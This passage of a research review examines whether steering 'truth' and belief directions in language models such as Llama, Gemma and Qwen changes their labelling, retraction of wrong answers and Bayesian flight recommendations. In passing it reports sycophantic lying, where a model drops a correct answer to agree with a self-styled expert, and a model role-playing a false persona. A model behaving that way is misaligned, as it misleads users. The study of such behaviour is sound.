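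The scaling may also have favoured the difference in means. Under Marks and Tegmark's rule, the edit from logistic regression is the projection of the difference in means onto the probe's direction, so it can't be longer than the difference in means. In the example, its length is 1.4 instead of 2. But length isn't the whole explanation. In a related experiment in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave all their edits the same length, and logistic regression still had the smaller effect.

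Marks and Tegmark compared these directions with one another but not with random ones. The direction that logistic regression found from "likely" passages had tiny effects, which suggests that not every edit changes the output much, though those edits may also have been small. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends random directions of the same size as a control, along with paraphrases and matched statements with reversed labels.

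### What else the direction could stand for

The edits are good evidence that Llama 2 uses something along this direction to label statements. This evidence addresses only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, use, and only for this task. It is less clear that the direction represents truth, because several other properties would also lead the model to answer "TRUE".

The direction could represent "about to answer TRUE" rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark learned it from statements with no label to predict, which counts against this interpretation. But they made the edits after two labelled examples, when the model could already have been preparing a label. Swapping the labels in the examples, so that true statements are labelled "FALSE", would separate the two possibilities. If the model follows the new convention, adding a truth direction should make "FALSE" more likely, while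 adding an answer direction should still favour "TRUE". Researchers can also test directions without using labels, but the results are less clear-cut. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a general truth direction made answers less truthful, although most topic-specific directions made them more truthful.

The direction could also represent how commonly something is said. Probes trained on the "likely" passages did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the model must represent more about truth than how probable the text is. But this result only shows what probes can decode. Marks and Tegmark tested the edits only on plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide. The "likely" direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 there, and they couldn't explain why it worked so well.

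A better test would be to repeat the edits on negated Spanish statements, where the more probable ending usually makes the statement false. A model that used probability sensibly would treat a probable ending in these statements as evidence of falsehood. Making the ending seem more probable should therefore favour "FALSE", whereas adding a truth direction should favour "TRUE".

The direction might instead represent whether a statement is widely accepted. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this is hard to rule out, because most statements that researchers can label with confidence are also ones that everyone accepts. Common misconceptions that the model correctly judges to be false would help. For example, a researcher could ask the model whether people use only ten per cent of their brains, and then whether most people believe that they do. Adding the direction should change only the first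 answer if it represents truth, and only the second if it represents acceptance.

There is some indirect evidence against this reading. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction separating what people in a past era believed from what they rejected was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The truth probe is therefore unlikely to simply measure acceptance in any era, but the result provides little evidence about acceptance today, and the paper warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models. Ordinary truth probes classified these falsehoods, which hardly anyone outside the experiment accepts, much like genuine knowledge. But documents written to implant a fact present it as accepted, so the probes could still have been measuring acceptance within the training text. More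 demanding probes could distinguish most of the implanted facts from true ones.

More narrowly, the direction might mark a match with a remembered fact. Marks and Tegmark suggest "accurate factual recall" as a concept a model might represent on the way to truth in general. To test this, a researcher could apply the direction to claims the model has to work out, such as the result of a long sum. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when the model must compute and store intermediate results. This finding is about probes, but it is a reason to take the narrower reading seriously.

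### Editing a premise

A statement's truth can also depend on the sentences before it, and in such cases the correct prediction is debatable. For example, a text might deny that December is during the winter in New York and then say that the city's days are shortest in December. A model that accepts the denial as a premise should judge the second claim less likely to be true, but the denial should not have this effect on a model that relies on what it learned in training.

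Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions. The prompt labeled a relevant premise "correct" or "incorrect" and then gave a proposed answer. A probe measured the probability the model assigned to that answer being true. These are the average probabilities for the 7B Llama 2 from a difference-in-means probe trained on prompts with premises.

| Before the answer | Answer that follows from the premise | Answer that contradicts it |
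|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premise called correct | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Premise called incorrect | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The probe responded to relevant premises in the right direction, but it also responded to irrelevant ones, which should not affect a measure of truth. A premise made of random letters shifted the probability about half as much as the relevant premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it about 0.6 times as much. For many probes trained without premises, irrelevant text had roughly as large an effect as relevant text.

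Schouten and colleagues then edited the 13B model's representation of the premise by subtracting the truth direction at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, in layers 8 to 14. They measured the later answer with the same probe. If the direction represents the truth of the premise, this edit should lower the probability of answers that follow from the premise and raise the probability of answers that contradict it, and it did both. An edit that made everything afterwards seem less true would have lowered both probabilities.

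The largest change was about ten percentage points. For comparison, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the prompt lowered the probability of a supported answer by about 26 points, as measured by a difference-in-means probe at layer 15. The internal edit may also have worked by changing the model's representation of the word "correct", which would have much the same effect as changing the premise's truth value. Because the outcome was also measured with a probe, the experiment links one internal state to a later one but doesn't show that the model's answer changed.

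The result doesn't rule out that the direction represents "widely accepted" rather than "true" either, since accepting a premise would make its consequences more acceptable too. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only a "limited degree of coherence", and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to them. The probes or the models could be at fault, but a defect in any one probing method is unlikely to be the cause, because several kinds of probe responded to irrelevant text.

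## Truth directions in other tasks and in conversation

When researchers ask a model to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", they ask directly about the property they have edited. People also rely on their beliefs when nobody asks them what is true, such as when they notice a mistake in what they have just said and correct it. If a truth direction belongs to a belief-like representation, editing it should also change this kind of behaviour, as a change of belief would.

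### Taking back a wrong answer

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction, defined as a model's immediate and unprompted acknowledgement that its answer is wrong. Yang and Jia used questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and "Name a child of Joe Jackson". They put an answer such as "Hillary Clinton" at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The model itself had generated the wrong answers. Yang and Jia kept only those that conflicted with its answers to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, so the model had the knowledge needed to recognize each mistake.

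The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On the questions about birthplaces, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 per cent of them, Olmo 2 7B retracted 13 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B retracted 11 per cent. On the questions about celebrities' children, the figures were 15, 2 and 3 per cent, respectively.

To find a belief direction, Yang and Jia trained a probe on 2,400 question-and-answer pairs from three unrelated quiz datasets. Half of the pairs had wrong answers. The probe was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. Measures of uncertainty, such as how often Llama gave the same answer on repeated attempts, hardly predicted retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that a model can treat an answer as correct while giving it, even if it would reject the same claim when asked separately.

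They then computed the difference in means between right and wrong quiz answers, and added or subtracted it only at the last token of each new answer. If this direction marks whether an answer is correct, pushing towards "incorrect" should make the model retract the answer, and pushing towards "correct" should prevent a retraction. The table gives Llama's results for 601 wrong and 601 right answers about birthplaces.

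| Edit | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 93% | 87% |
| Towards "correct" | 1% | 0% |

The edit towards "incorrect" made Llama take back right answers almost as often as wrong ones. The hypothesis predicts this result, though it would be a serious fault in a method for improving a chatbot. Someone who came to believe that a right answer was wrong should take it back too. Since the edit pushes every answer towards "incorrect", Llama should take back right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

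The same edit raised the share of wrong answers retracted to 84 per cent in Qwen and 76 per cent in Olmo. It also worked with other wordings of the question. When the question ended with "Just name one", Llama normally retracted 6 per cent of its wrong answers, and the edit raised this to 89 per cent.

Yang and Jia did not compare these edits with random ones of the same size. Damage to the model alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the two edits had opposite effects. But Yang and Jia chose the layers and strengths by trial and error, using ten wrong answers, and stronger edits disrupted the text. At twice the chosen strength, Olmo often wrote "Nope" or "notwithstanding" right after the name.

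### How the edit leads to a retraction

The direction might control something simpler than belief, such as whether the model stops writing. Without any push, Llama stopped writing immediately after 74 per cent of its answers about birthplaces. Pushing towards "incorrect" reduced this to less than 1 per cent, and pushing towards "correct" raised it to 99 per cent. Continuing for any reason gives the model more opportunity to retract its answer.

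Yang and Jia tested this by adding "is" after each name, so that Llama could not stop there. Llama then retracted 57 per cent of its wrong answers without any edit, compared with 97 per cent after the push towards "incorrect" and 32 per cent after the push towards "correct". Stopping therefore accounts for part of the effect, but the direction also influences what the model writes next.

Yang and Jia traced this second influence through attention. A token's attention weights determine how much information it receives from each earlier token, and the earlier tokens' value vectors contain that information. They copied each of these from an edited run into an unedited one.

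| What they copied into the unedited run | Birthplaces: wrong answers retracted | Celebrities' children: wrong answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 14% |
| Attention weights | 59% | 16% |
| Value vectors | 98% | 56% |
| Full edit, for comparison | 97% | 82% |

Most of the effect on retraction comes from changing the information that later tokens take from the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the value vectors, since Yang and Jia patched them in every layer but patched the attention weights in only 48 heads. Still, we would expect this result if the answer carried a mark that passed to later tokens and affected how the model continued.

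The direction could also represent "about to object" rather than "incorrect". It was learned from quiz data that contained no retractions, which is evidence against this. Yang and Jia also tried a direction learned from Llama's own retractions, and it worked less well. In more than half of the retractions it produced on the birthplace questions, Llama continued the name with "'s friend" or "'s son", so that the answer became a different person.

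A preliminary test on mathematics problems is harder to interpret. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong, located the first mistaken token in each solution, and edited the activations at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, a computer restarts 40 per cent of the way through a download, which then has to begin again. Llama had calculated the time for the remaining 60 per cent. When Yang and Jia pushed the activations towards "incorrect", Llama added that the download had to restart from the beginning, then solved the problem.

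The push towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38 per cent of these problems. The push towards "correct", which should have made Llama keep its mistakes, also led to the right answer in 18 per cent. Since Llama had got every problem wrong without an edit, some of the improvement probably came from disturbing the calculation, whatever the direction of the push. The gap of 20 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the direction's contribution than the full 38 per cent.

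### Separating general from specific truth directions

Yang and Jia derived their direction from quiz questions, and it worked on other factual questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* covers a wider range of truths, including definitions, everyday facts, logic, ethics and fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). It also covers sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

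In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a probe trained on any one of the first five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. On sycophantic lying, these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. To separate what the kinds share from what is peculiar to each, the researchers applied iterative nullspace projection, the procedure that Hao and Linzen used for number, in two stages:

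1. Apply the procedure to the examples from every domain together. The directions it deletes are the general ones.
2. Apply it again to what remains of the activations, one domain at a time. The directions it now finds are specific to that domain.

A fuller version adds intermediate steps that delete directions shared by some of the domains. Most of the remaining domain-specific directions labelled their own domain accurately but did little better than guessing on the others.

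A general direction found in this way need not be a single representation of truth. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones and 0 for any statement about arithmetic. The second is 1 for true statements about arithmetic, −1 for false ones and 0 for any statement about geography. A probe along (1, 1) classifies statements about both subjects perfectly, although the model represents truth separately for each. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that real general directions may be combinations of this kind, and that only the parts specific to each subject affect the output.

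The steering test used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, the researchers paired the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

score = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

They added a fixed multiple of each direction to the output of the MLP at layer 15. On average, the 14 specific directions raised the score by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the right answer is initially 10 times as likely as the wrong one, these changes make it about 10.5 and 9.3 times as likely, respectively. The edits changed the model's confidence but did not reliably switch its answer. Their effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score more than the general direction did.

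Effects this small need a comparison with random directions of the same length, which might also move the score by a few hundredths. There is also no clear reason to predict that the push will favour the right answer. In the labelling and retraction experiments, the edit changes how the model marks one claim, but here the same push applies whether the right or the wrong answer follows the question. If a direction means "this is true", the push should make both answers seem true.

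The effect of the general direction fits this description. It made both answers more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more. The successful specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the right one, as we might expect from a direction that means "this text is accurate". So the result is good evidence that the general direction is a poor tool for making Llama truthful, but weaker evidence that Llama doesn't use it.

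The test also included only factual questions, which favored directions learned from facts. To show that the model uses a separate mark for each domain, researchers would need to find that a direction learned from fiction changes answers about Frodo more than answers about France, and that a direction learned from facts does the opposite.

### The same edit before and after a conversation

The same edit can also have different effects within one subject. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the right answer. They ran the model on each question followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe on the activation at the answer to tell right answers from wrong ones.

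Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed when they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent, and the probe's results also reversed, with wrong answers now on the "factual" side. The probe had apparently learned which answer the context called for, which in ordinary prompts is also the true one. Directions learned from ordinary statements and tested by labelling may have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

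They then gave Gemma written conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them. In one, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are centres of energy in the body according to some Indian traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. To follow the probe through the conversation, they computed

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer and the sum runs over the questions q. By the end of the conversation, the margin for general questions was still positive, but the margin for questions about chakras had become negative. Gemma's answers had changed in the same way. It still got 95 per cent of the general questions right, but its accuracy on chakras had fallen from 78 per cent to zero.

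To steer the model, Lampinen and colleagues needed a direction at the token before the answer, so they trained another probe there to predict whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No". They pushed activations towards "Yes", first with only the question in the prompt and then with the whole conversation before the question. The table below illustrates the result with two invented questions.

| | Can opening a chakra cure an infection? | Do chakras lack scientific support? |
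|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Gemma's answer after the conversation | Yes | No |
| Effect of the edit with no conversation | Towards "Yes", which is wrong | Towards "Yes", which is right |
| Effect of the edit after the conversation | Towards "No", which is right | Towards "No", which is wrong |

The edit made "Yes" more likely with no conversation, as intended, but made "No" more likely after the conversation. A researcher who asked only questions like the first one would see the model's answers move towards the truth and might conclude that the edit had corrected a false belief. On the second question, however, the edit pushed the model further towards the wrong answer, so it had not corrected the belief.

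The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The direction may have come to represent something else during the conversation. Or it may still mark a claim as true while Gemma plays a character that says the opposite of what Gemma represents as true, like Herrmann and Levinstein's deceptive system. A character who sincerely believed in chakras would also get every question wrong, but marking a claim as true should still make that character say "Yes". Repeating the edit on general questions after the same conversation could test the second explanation. Gemma still answers those questions truthfully, so if the edit's effect reversed there too, a deceptive character couldn't be the reason.

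Lampinen and colleagues think the changes in the probe's results reflect the role Gemma is playing, not a lasting change in what it knows or believes. When they gave it a debate between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. When they added a final exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved partway back.

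The reversal does not happen in every conversation. After one about the model's own consciousness, steering had much the same effect as with no conversation. The steering also used a different direction from the one Lampinen and colleagues had followed through the conversations, so the results don't show that the direction they followed affects Gemma's answers. But the chakras result does show that an edit with the predicted effect in a short prompt can have the opposite effect in a long one. Yang and Jia changed the wording of their questions but kept the prompts short, so their edit might not work the same way after a long role-play.

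### Can one direction meet all four criteria?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to activations in the residual stream and to single attention heads. They find that large models are highly sensitive to truth (accuracy), that probes trained on varied data give truth directions that are consistent across subjects (uniformity), and that coherence is only moderate. For use, they report that steering along the probes' directions "reliably changes downstream behavior". The results are especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief according to some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

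An edit meets the criterion of use only if it reliably changes behaviour in the way one would expect from the edited belief. Steering changed Gemma's answers about chakras in one direction before the conversation and in the opposite direction after it. The evidence from retraction is stronger in this respect, because Yang and Jia could say in advance which edit should increase retractions and which should reduce them.

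A single representation should also meet all four criteria. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that the direction that could label every domain made answers slightly less truthful, while most of the directions that helped could label only one domain. If later work confirms this pattern, a model could contain one direction that is uniform across domains and others that it uses, but none that meets both criteria. Such a model could still have beliefs, but researchers could not assume that a probe that works on geography also works on medicine.

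Yang and Jia's direction has a different weakness. Llama appears to use it, but on their questions it poorly predicted whether an answer was correct, even though Llama had the relevant knowledge. This counts against its accuracy by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. Llama's beliefs could also be fragmented in the way Friedman and Duede describe, so that it treats "Clinton was born in New York City" as true when naming a politician but as false when asked about Clinton's birthplace.

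Editing one claim and checking several kinds of behaviour would be a better test than any of these experiments. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of the claim about Clinton's birthplace towards true, the model should label the claim "TRUE", stand by "Hillary Clinton" as an answer, and include Clinton in a list of politicians from New York City. It should still say that Clinton was born in 1947. A direction that meant only "stop writing here" could make the model stand by its answer, but it wouldn't make the model label the claim "TRUE" or add Clinton to the list. A direction that meant only "answer TRUE" would change just the label.

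## Flight recommendations: a belief test where the correct use can be calculated

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the model has to infer what a traveller likes from the flights they chose earlier, then recommend a new one. A short program can calculate both the right belief and the right answer for this task, whereas no rule specifies exactly how a belief about Hillary Clinton's birthplace should affect the rest of a conversation.

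### Calculating the right belief

The task comes from Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller and the model see three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The model recommends one and then learns which one the traveller chose. Each feature is converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the traveller gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price, for example, is a strong preference for cheap flights. The value of flight o to a traveller with weights θ is

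U(o, θ) = Σ θₖ oₖ,

where the sum runs over the four features. The traveller always chooses the flight with the highest value. Leaving out a traveller who is indifferent to everything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible sets of weights.

The model never sees the weights. Neither does the Bayesian program, which starts by giving all 624 sets the same probability and updates them after each choice by Bayes' rule:

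P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) P(θ) / P(choice).

The term P(choice | θ) is called the likelihood, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls unfortunate. It is the probability of the choice given the weights, which here is 1 if a traveller with those weights would choose that flight and 0 if not. The program then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility,

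EU(o) = Σ P(θ) U(o, θ),

where the sum runs over all possible sets of weights. Because U is a weighted sum, the program can get the same result by averaging the weights first and using the averages to value each flight.

Here is a smaller version with invented figures, two features and five possible travellers. The first three flights have (price, duration) values of (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), and the traveller chooses Flight 1.

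| Traveller cares about | Weights (price, duration) | Would choose | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | (−1, 0) | Flight 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mainly price | (−1, −0.5) | Flight 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both equally | (−1, −1) | Flight 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mainly duration | (−0.5, −1) | Flight 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Duration only | (0, −1) | Flight 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The average weights are now (−1, −0.25). Suppose the next three flights are (0.3, 0.8), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1). The first row below gives their expected utilities, and the other rows show what happens if a researcher changes the belief about one feature.

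| Belief | Average weights | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (−1, −0.25) | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.73 | Flight 2 |
| Strongly prefers short flights | (−1, −1) | −1.10 | −0.60 | −0.80 | Flight 2 |
| Strongly prefers long flights | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.60 | Flight 1 |
| Strongly prefers expensive flights | (1, −0.25) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.68 | Flight 3 |

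Each edit leads to a definite prediction, and for one of them the prediction is no change. The umbrella calculation could also give such predictions, but only after someone specified the penalties. Here the belief is about the traveller's weights, and the task supplies the goal.

The program's recommendation can be reasonable and still wrong. In the second round, a traveller who cares only about price would choose Flight 1, not the recommended Flight 2. Herrmann and Levinstein required beliefs to be accurate partly because reasonable beliefs are hard to identify, but in this task Bayes' rule identifies them.

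The experiment counts a recommendation as correct if the program would make it. This standard for using the belief is more open to dispute than the standard for forming it. Suppose the probabilities of the two remaining travellers were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal. Flight 1 would then be the more likely choice, but Flight 2 would still have the higher expected utility (−0.44 against −0.46), because the second traveller's preference is stronger. A model that maximized how often it guessed the traveller's choice would recommend Flight 1. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it has rivals, some of which treat risk differently.

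### Three versions of one model

Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly studied three versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, all from Qiu and colleagues. The original version had no training on the task and matched the traveller's choice only 37 per cent of the time after five rounds, little better than guessing. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models without such training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as everyone wanting the cheapest flight.

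Qiu and colleagues trained the other two versions on 6,240 conversations each, one to give the Bayesian program's recommendations and the other to give the traveller's true choices. After five rounds, the Bayes-trained model's recommendations matched the traveller's choice 76 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the choice-trained model and 81 per cent for the program itself.

A model learns more from a program's guesses than from the right answers because the guesses depend only on information available to the model. In the small example, the evidence after one round fits two travellers. Training on true choices would reward Flight 1 in some conversations and Flight 2 in others, even though the evidence is the same. Given that evidence, the program always recommends Flight 2.

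Qiu and colleagues suggested using probes and interventions to find out how the trained models do this. Tsvilodub and colleagues did so with four requirements, each harder to meet than the last:

1. The model makes the recommendations that the program would make.
2. It represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice as the expected-utility calculation would.

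On the first requirement, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the program in 84 per cent of cases and the choice-trained model in 69 per cent. The original model was close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the program's last choice. The choice-trained model showed a weaker preference when it disagreed, with averages of 48 and 26 per cent.

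For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the program's probabilities for the five possible weights on each feature. They scored the probes by how far their predictions diverged from the program's probabilities. A perfect probe scores 0, and one that gives every weight the same probability scores between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. At the best layer, the divergence for the belief after four rounds was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the choice-trained model. The beliefs became decodable between layers 15 and 25 of 42, but hardly became decodable at all in the original model.

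However, the quality of the decoded belief in a particular conversation didn't predict how closely the model's choice followed the program's. The probes can't tell us whether the models ignored these beliefs or used them correctly but the hard cases were hard for another reason, such as three almost equally good flights.

### Writing in a new belief

To change the model's belief about price, Tsvilodub and colleagues first built a prototype of the new belief. They averaged the model's activations over the 500 training conversations in which the program was most confident that the traveller liked expensive flights. They did the same for cheap flights and for both directions of the other three features, which gave eight prototypes at each layer.

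They then ran the model on a new conversation and mixed a prototype into its activations at the token that reports the traveller's fourth choice and at the next 32 tokens:

h̃ = (1 − α)h + αv, with α = 0.5.

Here h is the original activation and v is the prototype. With α at 0.5, the result is the average of the two. They did this in eight consecutive layers, 18 to 25, with a separate prototype for each layer. As a control, they mixed in random vectors of the same length. To get the prediction, they set the program's belief about the same feature to a weight of 1 or −1 and calculated its new recommendation.

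The program's recommendation changed in only 31 to 38 per cent of the 624 test conversations, so a model that ignored every edit would be right in more than 60 per cent of them. The same problem inflated the interchange intervention accuracy of a wrong hypothesis about nouns. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided it by averaging two figures. The first is the share of conversations that should change in which the model switches to the flight the program now recommends. The second is the share of those that shouldn't change in which the model keeps its answer. A model that ignored every edit would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. A model that switched every time would get 0 on the second, so it couldn't score above 0.5 either.

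The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and the eight prototypes gave results from 0.76 to 0.81. Random vectors hardly changed its answers. The choice-trained model scored 0.52.

In the conversations where the recommendation should have changed, the Bayes-trained model switched flights 66 per cent of the time when the edit altered the program's belief least and 88 per cent of the time when it altered the belief most. When the model switched, it chose the predicted flight in 83 to 85 per cent of cases, regardless of the size of the change. With three flights to choose from, an edit that only pushed the model off its original answer would lead it to the predicted flight about half the time.

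### How much of the model the edit had to cover

Editing a single token at a single layer had no effect on the recommendations. The next table shows how the result depended on the size of the edit for the Bayes-trained model and the prototype for long flights. The data come from a small sample that Tsvilodub and colleagues used to choose their settings.

| Strength (α) | Tokens after the fourth choice | Layers | Changed as predicted | Stayed as predicted | Score |
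|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 8 | 44% | 95% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 82% | 85% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 96% | 76% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 60% | 89% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 28% | 98% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 16% | 94% | 0.55 |

The number of tokens edited mattered more than the number of layers. At full strength, editing one layer across 32 tokens worked fairly well, while editing eight layers across four tokens did little. Testing only single positions would have given a false negative, even though Hao and Linzen could change the verb's number by editing only the subject noun.

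Stronger edits made the model switch its answer more often, including when it should have kept it. One likely reason is that a prototype for long flights averages over travellers with many different views about price, stops and departure times. Mixing it in moves the model's beliefs about those features towards a rough average, but the program's prediction assumes that those beliefs stay the same. So the edit probably fails the control condition to some extent, and more so at full strength.

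The edit also had to be made early enough in the network. It worked best at around layers 15 to 22 and had no effect in the upper layers, although probes could still decode the belief there. The model's choice between the flights begins to form in the same middle layers, so later positions had probably already received the relevant information before the upper layers. BERT showed the same pattern for grammatical number at the subject noun.

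A further experiment suggests why the belief is so spread out. Bayes' rule can be applied one round at a time, with each updated belief serving as the starting point for the next, or all at once:

P(θ | all choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice 1 | θ) × … × P(choice n | θ).

Updating a belief round by round gives the same result as combining all the rounds at the end, but only the round-by-round method needs a stored belief after every round. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked attention so that information could flow in only one of these ways. Agreement with the program fell from 84 to 56 per cent when the model could work only round by round, and to 68 per cent when it could only combine the rounds at the end. Blocking the same number of random tokens reduced it to between 28 and 38 per cent. The model therefore seems closer to combining the rounds at the end, though both restrictions made it work in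 a way it had never been trained for.

If the model does go back to the earlier rounds, the edit may be adding a new belief without removing the old source of information. The random control also suggests this. In the tuning sample, random vectors changed at most 4 per cent of the answers, even at full strength. If they were applied with the same formula as the belief edit, full strength would have left nothing of the original belief at those tokens in those layers. The experiment is good evidence that writing a belief at these tokens is enough to change the recommendation, but not that the model needs the belief that is normally there.

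### Better beliefs or better use of them?

The choice-trained model could be worse because its beliefs are worse or because it uses them less. To separate these possibilities, Tsvilodub and colleagues put each model's prototypes into the other.

| Edited model | Prototypes from the Bayes-trained model | Prototypes from the choice-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-trained | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Choice-trained | 0.61 | 0.52 |

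If the models differed only in their beliefs, the choice-trained model should have reached 0.77 with the better prototypes. It improved only to 0.61, so it also seems to make less use of the beliefs it receives. Part of the shortfall could instead come from a difference in encoding. The two models started from the same weights, but training may have changed how each one encodes a preference, so a vector from one might only partly work in the other. That could explain why both swaps fell short of 0.77, but not why the choice-trained model improved.

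The second comparison doesn't move vectors between models. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode each model's beliefs, put them into the exact expected-utility calculation, and checked how often the result matched the program's recommendation. The result matched in 86 per cent of cases with the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, only 2 points more often than that model's own recommendations did. It matched in 78 per cent with the choice-trained model's beliefs, 9 points more often than that model's own recommendations. The choice-trained model therefore had information about the traveller that it failed to turn into good recommendations. The Bayes-trained model did about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, although similar match rates don't prove that it performs the same calculation.

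Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, found a similar gap in a model that had to learn a user's taste in films by asking questions. After training only on a Bayesian program's questions and recommendations, the model picked the user's best film 8.5 per cent of the time. An exact calculation from the same questions and answers recovered much of the program's success, so the model had asked useful questions but used the answers poorly. Training it to write down its beliefs before recommending raised its success to 34.5 per cent. Other kinds of training can also close such a gap. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model tested, but several models didn't use this information in their answers until they were trained to be assistants.

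Tsvilodub and colleagues probably go too far in reading the score of 0.52 as a sign that the choice-trained model doesn't use its encoded beliefs. This model agrees with the program more than twice as often as chance would predict, so information about the traveller must somehow affect its answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues also chose the layers, tokens and strength of the edit using the Bayes-trained model. The choice-trained model may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens, or in a form that these prototypes don't capture.

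### A belief or a habit of recommending?

The results also vary between models. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the edit on Bayes-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though probes could decode beliefs from both. Qwen also gained about as much from the exact calculation after Bayesian training (7 points) as after training on true choices (6 points). So even for this one task, the evidence that Bayesian training teaches a model to use its beliefs comes mainly from Gemma and Llama.

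All of these models were trained specifically on the task, which may have created the belief and its use together. The original Gemma had almost no such belief to edit. It is unclear how far the trained skill extends. Qiu and colleagues found that Bayes-trained Gemma also did better at recommending hotels (66 per cent correct, compared with 37 for the original) and products in an online shop (73 compared with 54), but Li, Chang and Garcia found no transfer from two of their tasks to a third. Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian answer for the shop, because its customers' possible preferences are too many and too hard to specify.

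The belief is unusual because it represents four preferences of one imaginary person, rather than whether sentences in general are true or false. Each preference needed its own prototypes. Because the belief is about what someone else wants, it is easy to confuse with a goal. A model will recommend expensive flights if it believes the traveller likes them, but also if it has acquired a habit of recommending them. The exact calculation can't distinguish these cases, since it gives the same flight for both.

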